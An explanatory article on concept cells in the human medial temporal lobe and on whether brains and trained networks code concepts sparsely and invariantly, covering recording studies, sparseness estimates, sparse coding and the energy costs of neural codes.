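# Why Brains and Trained Networks Might Code Concepts Sparsely and Invariantly

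## Concept cells and the question of why they exist

A concept cell is a neuron that responds to one or a few particular people, places or objects, across different pictures of them and their written and spoken names. These cells are found in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is needed to form new long-term memories. They bear on a long-running debate among theorists over whether brains and artificial neural networks represent concepts more efficiently by giving each concept its own cell or by spreading it over many cells that also represent other concepts.

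The founding observation comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in eight epilepsy patients, whose seizures drugs did not control, to find where the seizures began. Fine wires at the electrode tips recorded nearby neurons while the patients looked at pictures on a laptop. In the first session, the team showed about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and then identified the pictures that at least one neuron had responded to. In the second session, they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object in those pictures.

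In a session of 87 pictures, one cell in a patient's left hippocampus fired to all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired an average of about five spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and almost none before. It was silent or nearly silent for other faces, famous or not, and, oddly, silent for pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume (though not other images of Catwoman) and the letters of her name. In a third case, a wire recording several neurons at once picked up responses to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The two buildings look somewhat alike, so the responses to both could reflect their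 appearance, but the printed words share no visual feature with either building.

The team tested invariance by asking how well a unit's spike count separated the pictures of one subject from all the rest. They plotted hits against false alarms as they lowered a threshold on that count. The area under the curve is 1 when every picture of the subject drives the unit harder than every other picture, and about 0.5 when its responses do not distinguish them. A unit passed if its area exceeded those for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these passed. Only eight of the 132 responded selectively to both a subject and its written name, so invariance rarely extended to text in this sample. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes the same group's later report of a hippocampal neuron that fired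 to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

These cells were puzzling because they closely resembled a coding scheme that most researchers had dismissed as wasteful. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale dispute the prevailing view that the visual system identifies things by a pattern of activity over many neurons, each of which helps to represent many categories. The case for that view starts with a counting argument.

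### Local, sparse and dense codes

A representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus or thought evokes in a set of units, which are neurons or their counterparts in an artificial network. Suppose six units, each either on (1) or off (0), must represent four items. Here are three ways to do it.

| | Local code | Sparse distributed code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 100000 | 110000 | 111000 |
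| Neighbour | 010000 | 011000 | 100110 |
| Eiffel Tower | 001000 | 001100 | 010101 |
| Dog | 000100 | 100100 | 001011 |
| Units active per item | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Patterns of this kind that six units allow | 6 | 15 | 20 |

In the local code each unit stands for one item, so if unit 1 fires, the item is the grandmother. In the two distributed codes unit 1 also fires for something else, and only the joint activity of several units identifies the item. Distributed codes can represent more items with the same number of units. Six units can represent six items locally, fifteen if two units fire for each item, and twenty if three do. The gap widens as units are added. A hundred units can represent a hundred items locally, but about 10^29 if fifty units fire for each item.

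The table shows two kinds of sparseness. Population sparseness is the fraction of units active for one item, read along a row. It is one sixth in the local code and one half in the dense one. Lifetime sparseness is the fraction of items to which one unit responds, read down a column of digits. A unit with a low value is selective. Averaged over the whole table, the two measures must agree because both count the same 1s, but a single unit's lifetime sparseness can differ from that average. If unit 1 fired for all four items and the other five never fired, population sparseness would be one sixth, as in the local code, but the network could not distinguish a dog from the Eiffel Tower.

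Whether a code is local also depends on what it is supposed to represent. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with a model of reading that has one layer of units for letters in each position and another for whole words. The letter layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, because the word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also serves many other words. They also distinguish sparseness from what they call perplexity, the degree to which the things that activate a neuron are unrelated. A neuron that fires rarely may still respond to unrelated things.

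### Sparseness without invariance

A response is invariant if it stays the same when the concept's appearance changes. Quian Quiroga and colleagues applied the term more loosely, to units that responded mainly to different pictures of one individual or object but could also respond to others. This definition doesn't depend on how many units fire, so Connor (2005), in *Friends and grandmothers*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, drew sparseness and invariance as separate axes, with all four combinations possible.

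| | Changes with appearance | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse** | Idealised edge detectors | Concept cells |
| **Dense** | Raw pixels | A dense embedding trained to ignore appearance |

Raw pixels are neither sparse nor invariant. Edge detectors are sparse but not invariant. Each of these cells fires when a line at one angle crosses one small patch of the visual field, and few fire for a given image, but different ones fire if the face in the image moves or turns. An embedding, the list of numbers that a trained network assigns to an input, can be invariant without being sparse. Training can make it nearly the same for every photograph of one person while most of its numbers stay well away from zero.

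Real visual cortex only roughly fits its corner of the table. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reviews evidence that lifetime sparseness in the primary visual cortex is moderate and varies widely between neighbouring cells, some of which respond to a large fraction of natural images. Sparseness and invariance are still logically separate. A brain could keep activity low with cells that each fire for a single photograph, or achieve invariance with a dense embedding. Concept cells have both properties, and an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the other.

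### From gnostic units to the neuron doctrine

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed cells of this sort in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to oriented lines and suggested that later stages combine the outputs of earlier ones. Konorski extended this hierarchy to single units for whole percepts, such as a familiar face, and called them gnostic units. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) quotes a passage in which Hubel doubted that a cell for one's grandmother exists but admitted that he had no good alternative.

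The term "grandmother cell" came from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT. In it, a fictional neurosurgeon cured a patient of his troubled relationship with his mother by removing the cells that encoded her, then moved on to grandmothers. *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"* (Gross, 2002) dates the story to 1967, while Barwich dates it to 1969. The later date seems more likely because the patient is the hero of *Portnoy's Complaint*, a novel published in 1969. Lettvin did not know of Konorski's proposal.

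Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, developed the most influential theoretical version of the idea. In *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow (1972) stated five "dogmas". The first is that nervous function should be explained at the level of single cells and their interactions. The second is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. This builds on his 1961 argument that sensory systems remove redundancy from their input. Barlow proposed a college of cardinals, a small number of cells that fire together and each contribute something specific, in place of the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined at the top of the brain. His proposal is closer to the middle column of the first table than to the left one.

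### Are concept cells grandmother cells?

In the strict sense, a grandmother cell is a neuron that responds to exactly one concept and whose firing alone signals that concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found any, partly because eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals or objects. A half-hour session also tests only a tiny part of what a patient knows, and the team had found effective pictures quickly, which would be surprising if each cell responded to only one concept. They stated their position in the title of a later paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008).

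The crudest version of the hypothesis, a single neuron for each concept, fails because a recording would almost never include the neuron for a given concept. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons. If only one of them stood for Aniston, a session that recorded fifty would have a one in twenty million chance of including it. Nobody in the dispute defends that version, and even in Lettvin's story the surgeon had to remove several thousand cells.

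In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers defends a milder version of the grandmother cell theory. In this version, a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and less strongly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. He argues, with some justification, that critics test a different theory. For example, in 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that cells in monkey visual cortex encode human faces along about fifty dimensions, and they concluded that no cells stand for individuals. But the monkeys did not know the people, and no version of the theory predicts a dedicated cell for a stranger.

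Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers cannot specify what counts as one thing. They argue that no cell can have learned to represent a particular piece of toast, because a person encounters it only once. A cell for toast in general would blur distinctions that sometimes matter, and if recognition draws on a cell for every past piece of toast, the code is distributed after all. Bowers answers that a brain needs a unit only for what it can identify, so one cell for tulips in general is enough unless the person can tell individual tulips apart. This addresses the objection about how many cells are needed, but leaves open how a system with fixed categories would handle distinctions that matter only occasionally.

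Another of their objections is a stronger reason not to use concept cells as evidence. Bowers's theory is about visual recognition, but concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, and patients who have lost parts of that region on both sides generally have no trouble perceiving images. So even a perfectly selective hippocampal cell would not show that the visual system recognises anyone using single cells. *Grandmother cells* (2016) raises a weaker, clinical objection, that no reported patient has lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. It is weaker because damage would cause such a loss only if all the cells for that object were close together.

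Roy (2020) goes further than Bowers and treats concept cells and grandmother cells as the same thing. His paper is a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, in which Barwich called the grandmother cell a failed idea and sparse coding a different theory. Roy points out that researchers describe both concept cells and grandmother cells as selective, abstract and invariant across the senses. He also argues that a cell whose firing has a meaning of its own cannot belong to a population code, but the first table contains a counterexample. In its sparse distributed code, unit 1 means "grandmother or dog", which is informative and interpretable, but you still need a second unit to decide between them.

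The disagreement is partly about terminology. Bowers counts sparse codes as one kind of distributed code, but Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) point out in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* that neuroscientists usually contrast the two. The part that matters for efficiency is how many concepts share a cell. If the number is in the tens or hundreds, as the researchers who recorded concept cells later estimated, these cells belong to a sparse distributed code.

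### What "efficient" can mean

A code can reduce the number of neurons, spikes, synapses (the connections between neurons) or training examples needed, or the effort of reading it out, but reducing one of these often increases another. The local code in the first table needs the most neurons, since six of them can represent only six items, but the fewest spikes, since each item needs only one. It is also easy to read out, because a downstream neuron that should fire only for the grandmother needs one connection, compared with two under the sparse distributed code and three under the dense one. Redundancy reduces these savings. A local code with a thousand copies of each cell, to protect against cell death, uses a thousand spikes where the version in the table uses one.

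Arguments for sparse and invariant codes differ in which of these demands they focus on. Under Barlow's second dogma, the brain minimizes the number of active neurons, regardless of how many are silent. Arguments based on the brain's energy supply focus on the number of spikes. Others concern how many patterns a given number of synapses can store before they interfere, or how many examples a network needs to learn. Roy focuses on readout. With a concept cell, the rest of the brain doesn't have to interpret the same scattered pattern repeatedly. That benefit depends on invariance as much as on sparseness, because if a cell fired for only one photograph of the grandmother, every later stage would still have to work out which other photographs show her.

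## How sparse and how invariant the recorded cells are

A theory of concept cells has to explain how many things each cell responds to and how consistently it responds to different pictures of the same thing. Researchers estimate both from small samples of neurons and pictures, so the estimates depend heavily on how they generalise from those samples.

### What the recordings leave out

The patients spend a few days to a couple of weeks in hospital with the electrodes in place. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the first, or screening, session. Each of about 100 pictures appears six times, for one second each time, in mixed order, and the patient presses a key to indicate whether it shows a person.

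Each wire records several neurons at once, so the researchers sort the spikes by shape and assign each shape to a neuron. A "unit" in these studies is either one neuron or a group whose spikes they could not separate. Sorting matters because the most selective cells rarely fire. On one wire in a patient's hippocampus, the team detected 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Only 1% came from a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal, and the team could see that response only after separating the neuron's spikes from the rest.

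Whether a unit "responded" depends on the threshold. In *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*, a doctoral thesis that analyses these recordings, Waydo (2008) required a unit to fire at least two spikes and to exceed its average rate before the picture appeared by five standard deviations under a stricter threshold, or three under a looser one.

Two features of the method probably make the cells look less selective than they are. First, electrodes detect only neurons that fire, so silent ones are not counted. Waydo cites an estimate that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode (a four-wire probe) in one part of the hippocampus, but experimenters typically identify only one to five units per electrode. Second, researchers choose pictures to suit the patient. Pictures of relatives, the patients themselves and the researchers who visit them are the most likely to evoke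 a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. Rey and colleagues recorded one cell that responded to pictures of Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, when they were constantly in the news. Less familiar subjects would probably have activated fewer cells.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Some of the recorded cells may not represent objects at all, and including them makes the average cell look more selective than the cells that do represent objects.

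### From a hundred pictures to everything a person knows

Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things that could appear in a picture. This fraction is its lifetime sparseness. If experimenters choose *S* pictures at random, the probability that the cell responds to exactly *k* of them follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [S! / (k! (S − k)!)] × a^k × (1 − a)^(S − k)

The last two terms give the probability that the cell responds to one particular set of *k* pictures and to no others. The first term is the number of such sets.

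One cell's responses are not enough to estimate *a* precisely. If a cell responds to one picture out of 100, the simplest estimate is 1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.2% to 5%, assuming every value of *a* was equally plausible beforehand. For someone who recognises 20,000 things, the cell would then respond to between roughly 50 and 1,000 of them. A cell that fires only for Jennifer Aniston in one session could easily fire for hundreds of things that nobody showed the patient.

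Waydo and his colleagues narrowed the range in 2006 by pooling 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They assumed that all units share the same *a* and respond independently of each other. For each session, they counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that drove at least one unit, then used Bayes' rule to work out how probable those counts made each value of *a*. Averaging over the sessions gave these results:

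| Threshold for a response | Most likely *a* | Mean | 95% probability that *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard deviations | 0.23% | 0.54% | 1.4% |
| Three standard deviations | 0.70% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If all cells share the same *a*, it is also the population sparseness, the fraction of cells that fire for one picture. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so about 5 million would fire if *a* is 0.54%, and a little over 2 million if it is 0.23%. Rey and colleagues cite the same 2006 work for a figure of under a million, but that would require *a* to be below 0.1%.

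Waydo assumed that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. At 0.54%, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them, which is very selective but far from a grandmother cell. He treats his estimate of *a* as an upper bound because of the silent cells and the familiar pictures. But when he excluded half of the unresponsive units, in case they serve another function, the estimate under the stricter threshold rose to 0.9%.

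He also considers whether the cells might instead signal that something is recent or familiar. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking. The fraction would be the same, but the number of concepts per cell would be much smaller.

### Why one value of sparseness does not fit

The assumption that all cells share one value of *a* is wrong. If that value were 0.54%, an average session with 42 units and 88 pictures should contain 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 effective pictures. The real sessions averaged 7.9 and 16.4. Waydo judged that the model agreed very well with the data, but this seems too favorable because the model predicts twice as many responsive units as he found.

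Collins and Jin showed in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* that a lower value doesn't solve the problem. At 0.23%, the model predicts the right number of responsive units (7.7) but only 8.1 effective pictures. The responses must be concentrated in fewer cells than the model allows, so some cells respond to many more pictures than others. Collins and Jin proposed two populations, a small one that responds fairly broadly and a large one that hardly responds.

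In their own fit, they took 51 as the number of units that responded to a single picture in the screening sessions of Quian Quiroga and colleagues. But 51 is the number of units that passed the invariance test, and eight of those responded to two individuals or objects.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, repeated the analysis with better data. They used counts from Florian Mormann and colleagues (2008) of how many pictures each unit responded to, out of an average of 97 per session. The table compares the counts for 1,194 hippocampal units with those the binomial formula gives for Magyar and Collins's fitted values of *a*.

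| Pictures the unit responded to | Units recorded | Expected with one population | Expected with two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

With one population, the best fit is *a* = 0.26%, which predicts about three units that respond to three or more pictures, but the recordings contain 32. A higher *a* would produce more of these units but leave too few that respond to nothing. Adding a group of silent cells improves the fit, but the recordings still contain more units that respond exactly once than the model predicts. In the fit with two active populations, about 6% of the units respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 94% respond to only 0.1%.

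The entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus, shows a similar split, with 5% of units responding to 3.2% of pictures and the rest to about 0.05%. The two-population model fits less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring region that responds to scenes.

This doesn't show that there are two kinds of neuron. Magyar and Collins acknowledge that their method can't distinguish one population from several with similar sparseness, so a continuous spread with a few broadly responding cells might fit the data as well. They also suggest that the groups may reflect the choice of pictures. A cell that almost never fires for film stars might fire often for pieces of music.

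The average sparseness over both hippocampal groups is about 0.25%, close to Waydo's most likely value, so his lower figure of roughly 2 million active cells per picture still holds. But because of the split, hardly any cell has a sparseness near that average. The small group supplies about 60% of all responses and makes up around two in five of the units that respond at least once, so anyone who looks only at responsive cells will think the typical cell is much less selective than it is.

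### How much depends on the silent cells

Is the sparse majority selective enough for each cell to represent a single concept? Magyar and Collins relate the two quantities as follows:

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts

Many units contain more than one neuron, and allowing for this lowers the majority's sparseness from 0.1% to about 0.06%. If a person has 20,000 concepts and one is active at a time, each cell in the majority represents about 12. But Magyar and Collins think 20,000 is much too low, because people can remember thousands of pictures from a single day. If a person has a million concepts, the number they use as an illustration, each of these cells represents about 600.

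Counting the silent cells could lower these numbers. Let K be the number of neurons within range of the electrodes divided by the number researchers detect. If the undetected neurons belong to the sparse majority, that group's true sparseness is lower by a factor of K. The broad group's sparseness hardly changes, because its cells usually respond to several pictures and are therefore detected. Collins and Jin estimate K at about 30, assuming 130 neurons in range of each electrode, two units per electrode and about two neurons per unit.

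| K | Sparseness of the majority | Concepts per cell if a person has 20,000 | Concepts per cell if a person has 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 12 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.006% | 1.2 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.002% | 0.4 | 20 |

These figures assume that one concept is active at a time. If a picture activates several related concepts at once, the number of concepts per cell falls in proportion.

Collins and Jin conclude that the sparse cells could represent 100,000 or more categories, enough for them to be grandmother cells. This is possible, but the recordings don't show it, because the calculation assumes that the silent cells would respond if experimenters found the right picture. If those cells never respond to anything, the cells that do fire still represent a dozen or more concepts each. The estimate of 130 neurons also comes from tetrodes, while the patients have single wires, so a theory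 that needs exactly one concept per cell relies on a number that nobody has measured in these patients.

It can also be hard to say what counts as one concept. Researchers later found that the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and that another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Magyar and Collins suggest that such a cell might represent a memory in which both people appear. The cell would then have one meaning, which the experimenters had misidentified. But this can't explain the cells that respond to a dozen pictures unless the pictures each cell responds to also share a theme.

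### Graded responses in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys seem to contradict all of this. In 1995 Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee measured how cells in the macaque temporal cortex responded to 23 faces and 45 other images. They reported an average sparseness of 33% for all the images and 60% for the faces alone. Waydo describes the responses to faces as graded, meaning that a cell fired at many different rates to different faces instead of firing for only a few.

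Part of the difference comes from how Rolls measures sparseness. His measure has no threshold:

sparseness = (mean firing rate)² / mean of (firing rate)²

For a cell that is either silent or firing at one fixed rate, this measure equals the fraction of stimuli that the cell responds to. For a cell whose rates follow an exponential distribution, with many weak responses and progressively fewer strong ones, it equals 50%. But the measure is very sensitive to background firing. If a cell fires five spikes per second for 5% of pictures and none for the others, the measure is 5%. If the same cell fires one extra spike per second for every picture, the measure rises to 57%, although the cell still fires more for the same pictures.

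When Waydo applied this formula to the human recordings, he got an average of 37.8%, or 16.6% after subtracting each cell's background rate. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the same cells responded to an average of 1.5% of pictures. So figures of 33% in monkeys and about 1% in humans don't show that human cells are thirty times more selective.

The monkey results still matter because a threshold discards any information in the differences between weaker responses, and graded responses to many faces could be what identifies a face. The two sets of recordings also come from different stages of processing. Rolls and Tovee recorded in visual cortex, which feeds into the medial temporal lobe. But Rolls has reported a similar value, 34%, for cells in the macaque hippocampus that respond to where the animal is looking. Waydo also points out that the published data don't make clear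 whether the face cells respond in the same way to different pictures of one face, so some of the variation may reflect the pictures and not the identity of the individuals.

### How many of the cells are invariant

Researchers can test a cell for invariance only after they find a picture that makes it respond, so the invariance of most recorded cells is unknown. In the original study, 51 units passed the test, which was 39% of those that responded but only 5% of those recorded.

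Later studies found higher proportions among selective cells. In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) cite two independent studies in which 72% and 77% of visually selective cells responded to different pictures of the same concept. An earlier study by their group, which required a high level of abstraction, found 53%. The studies used different criteria and covered slightly different regions, so the safest conclusion is that more than half of the selective cells in the hippocampus and amygdala are invariant to some degree. The parahippocampal cortex is an exception because its cells are less selective and don't respond consistently to written and spoken names.

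Decoding tests the cells' invariance more directly. Rey and colleagues report that researchers could tell from the cells' firing which person a patient was looking at, but usually not which picture of that person.

The concept that a cell responds to stays constant, but the strength of the response varies. Rey and colleagues showed patients the same pictures 25 to 35 times and found that responses weakened over about 15 presentations before levelling off above the background rate. In experiments that showed pictures very briefly, cells fired when the patient recognised the picture and stayed silent when the patient did not, even though the picture and its duration were identical.

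Mackay and colleagues found that the response also depends on whether the patient is forming a memory. They recorded 3,681 units in 13 patients, who had to learn where each picture appeared in a three-by-three grid, count backwards for 15 seconds, and then recall its position. In the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex, cells that responded to particular pictures fired more when the patient later remembered the position correctly. The difference was modest, between 0.21 and 0.36 standard deviations.

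In the parahippocampal cortex, 8.8% of cells responded to particular squares of the grid, and these cells also fired more before successful recall. The hippocampus and amygdala contained no more location cells than the team found after shuffling the labels. This suggests that separate cells code what a picture shows and where it appears, rather than one cell coding each combination. But the team averaged each cell's response over all trials with its preferred pictures, so a cell could still have fired somewhat more when the picture was in one square than in another.

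Most of the memory effect comes from the selective cells, but entorhinal cells with no significant response to any picture or location also fired slightly more, by 0.14 standard deviations, on trials that the patient later remembered. If such cells contribute to memory even weakly, estimates based only on cells with significant responses will understate how many neurons take part.

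## Saving spikes: redundancy, energy and sparse activity

The recordings suggest that about 0.25% of hippocampal cells fire for a given picture. Barlow gave a reason to expect such sparse activity in 1961, long before anyone recorded a concept cell. Sensory signals are redundant, so a good code can convey them with few spikes.

### Redundancy reduction

Barlow's argument uses information theory, which measures how much uncertainty a signal removes. This amount is the signal's entropy, the average of −log2(probability) over all the states the signal can take. An on-off unit that is on half the time carries one bit, the most such a unit can carry, while one that is on 10% of the time carries 0.47 bits. A group of units is redundant if its joint activity carries less information than the maximum the units could carry.

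Suppose that two neighbouring light receptors are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time, because neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. They could carry two bits but carry only 1.47, because the second receptor adds just 0.47 bits to the first. If we replace the second receptor's signal with a unit that fires only when the two receptors disagree, the new pair still determines the state of both receptors, but the average number of active units falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Barlow proposed that sensory pathways recode their input in this way, so that common, predictable inputs produce fewer spikes than surprising ones.

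The retina reduces redundancy in a similar way. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, a textbook, describes how light at the centre of a retinal ganglion cell's patch of the visual field excites the cell, while light around the centre inhibits it. The cell therefore responds mainly to brightness that the surrounding light doesn't predict. Ganglion cells also stay silent until their input is strong, which makes their activity sparse and further reduces correlations between them. Some correlation remains, so the retina follows Barlow's principle only in part.

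But removing redundancy doesn't always produce sparse activity. A hundred of the disagreement units above, if independent, carry 47 bits with ten units active on average. Forty-seven independent units that each fire half the time carry the same 47 bits, with about 23 active. A file compressor produces the second kind of code because it minimises the length of the file. Using few units also suits the optic nerve, which has only about a million fibres. The visual cortex has many more neurons than the nerve has fibres, so it has room for the first kind. Barlow therefore needed a further reason for his second dogma, that the brain minimises the number of active neurons.

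### Learning a sparse code from images

Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned the preference for few active units into a learning algorithm in 1996. They assumed that an image is a sum of features, only a few of which are present at once. In the version that *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives, the network minimises this cost:

cost = Σₙ (sₙ − Σ_d φ_dn v_d)² + λ Σ_d |v_d|

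Here sₙ is the brightness of pixel *n* relative to the average, v_d is the activity of unit *d*, and φ_dn is how much that unit adds to pixel *n* when it is active. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the image and the sum of the active features. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The algorithm alternates between inference, which finds the activities for one image, and learning, which changes the features.

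A simple way to do inference is to update one unit at a time. For each unit, the algorithm subtracts the other units' reconstruction from the image. It then multiplies the remainder by the unit's feature, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get a match score. If each feature has length one, the best new activity is the score moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the score is within λ/2 of zero.

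Take a two-pixel image with values (1, −0.1), and let λ be 0.2. Unit A has the feature (1, 0) and unit B has (0.8, 0.6). A's match score is 1.0 and B's is 0.74, so both would respond strongly if they were simple filters. Inference subtracts λ/2 = 0.1 from A's score, which sets its activity to 0.9. A then reconstructs (0.9, 0), leaving a remainder of (0.1, −0.1). B's score against this remainder is only 0.02, below the threshold of 0.1, so B stays silent. A already accounts for most of what B would have responded to, and this competition makes the code sparse.

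The learning step holds the activities fixed and adds to each feature a small multiple of its unit's activity times the remainder. With a multiple of 0.5, chosen to be large for this example, A's feature becomes (1.045, −0.045). Rescaling it to length one gives (0.999, −0.043), which is closer to the direction of the image. B's feature doesn't change because B was silent. Without rescaling, the network could reduce the penalty just by making its features larger and its activities smaller.

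When Olshausen and Field trained their network on patches of natural images, it learned features that were small edges, each at a particular place, angle and scale. These features closely resembled the patterns that drive "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex. This was a success for the theory because the cost function has no term for edges.

None of the features was an invariant concept, because the cost function penalizes errors in reconstructing pixels, so the code has to preserve the position of each edge and the lighting. A unit that responded equally to every photograph of Jennifer Aniston would have to add the same pattern of pixels to all of them, which would reconstruct most of them badly. Sparse coding can find more abstract features if its input is already abstract. Researchers do this with language models by applying sparse autoencoders, which developed from sparse coding,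 to the models' internal activity. Unlike firing rates, the activities in this cost function can be negative, and a later section covers what changes when they can't be.

Recordings from sensory areas agree with the prediction that few cells respond at once. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* cites studies in which an average of 2.5% of cells in the primary visual cortex responded to a natural image, 5% in the auditory cortex to a sound, and 10% in the olfactory cortex to a smell.

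Whether a sparse code is best depends on what the code is for. In 2018 work described in the textbook, Matthew Chalk and colleagues compared codes for reconstructing past stimuli with codes for predicting future ones. The best codes were sparse and highly selective for reconstruction, but distributed across less selective cells for prediction. This is because a prediction has to be quick, and each cell in a sparse code responds to only a small part of the stimulus.

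### Counting code words

Keeping most cells silent limits how much information a population of neurons can carry. Suppose that 100 neurons are each either on or off and that exactly *K* are on at any moment. The number of possible patterns is "100 choose K", or 100! / (K! (100 − K)!), and the most information a pattern can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

| Active neurons (*K*) | Capacity in bits | Bits per active neuron |
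|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 26 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 69 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 96 | 1.9 |

Reducing the number of active neurons from 50 to five cuts the capacity by almost three quarters, but each active neuron then carries nearly three times as much information. The local code, with one active neuron, carries the least information in total but the most per active neuron. These figures are upper limits because they assume that all patterns are equally common and that the receiver never confuses two patterns, even if they differ by only one pair of neurons.

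The lost capacity may not matter much for naming concepts. Choosing one of 20,000 concepts takes 14.3 bits, and three active neurons out of 100 can provide 17.3. A local code for the same concepts needs 20,000 neurons but activates only one at a time, so that neuron carries all 14.3 bits. Adding more silent neurons raises the bits per active neuron without limit. But silent neurons also use energy, so the most energy-efficient code is not the sparsest possible one.

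### The best fraction of active neurons

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, asked which level of activity gives the most information for the energy spent. A simple version of their argument starts with neurons that are independent of each other and active with probability *p*. A silent neuron costs one unit of energy and an active one costs *r* units. The information and the cost per neuron are:

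information: H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

cost: E(p) = (1 − p) + r p

The ratio H/E peaks where a small increase in *p* raises both quantities by the same proportion, so that H′/H = E′/E. The derivative of H is log2((1 − p)/p) and the derivative of E is r − 1. Substituting these and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves r log2(1 − p) = log2 p, or:

p = (1 − p)^r

If activity uses no more energy than silence (*r* = 1), the best active fraction is one half, as in a compressed file. This fraction falls as activity uses more energy relative to silence.

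| Cost of an active neuron relative to a silent one (*r*) | Best fraction active | Bits per unit of energy, compared with half the neurons active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | the same |
| 10 | 17% | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 3.3% | 2.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 3.8 times |

The peak is broad. At *r* = 100, any fraction between 1% and 10% gives more than four fifths of the best possible yield. But a code can also be too sparse. At the hippocampal average of 0.25%, the yield is about 40% of the best, hardly more than with half the neurons active, because silent neurons use most of the energy. For 0.25% to be the optimum, an active neuron would have to use about 2,400 times as much energy as a silent one.

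In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry proved a more general result for signals with any number of levels, each requiring its own amount of energy. In the best code, the probability of a level falls exponentially with the energy it requires. With two levels, this reduces to the equation above.

Balasubramanian and his co-authors also showed when the equation applies. An animal exploring without urgency can gather information slowly, so it should maximise bits per unit of energy. A cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information quickly, so its best code uses the least energy that achieves the required rate, which can mean a much higher fraction of active neurons. They also found that noise strongly affects the best code, which they had to compute numerically when noise was included.

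### What a spike costs

The prediction depends on *r*, which researchers can estimate by adding up the energy a neuron uses. Most of that energy goes to pumping ions back across the cell membrane. A silent neuron has to do this continuously to maintain its resting voltage, and each spike lets more ions into both the neuron that fires and the neurons it signals to.

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin made the first detailed budget of this kind for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). One spike and its effects at synapses use about 710 million molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. That is 1.6 times what a neuron and its share of supporting cells use in one second when the neuron is silent. The ratio *r* is therefore about 1 + 1.6*f*, where *f* is the number of spikes per second. This makes *r* about 7.4 for a cell that fires four times a second and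 65 for one that fires 40 times a second, and the equation then gives best fractions of about 20% and 5%.

Attwell and Laughlin got a similar figure, about 15% at four spikes a second, by calculating how little energy a group of neurons could use to represent a fixed number of conditions. A local code, with one neuron per condition, needs 100 neurons for 100 conditions. A code that represents each condition by a pair of active neurons needs only 15, because 15 neurons form 105 pairs. If each neuron uses one unit of energy at rest and another 6.4 when active, the local code uses 100 + 6.4 = 106.4 units and the pair code uses 15 + 12.8 = 27.8. With 10,000 conditions, the local code uses 200 times as much energy as the best distributed code. The local code uses the least energy for 100 conditions only if active cells fire more than 60 times a second, and for 1,000 conditions only if they fire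 more than 600 times a second.

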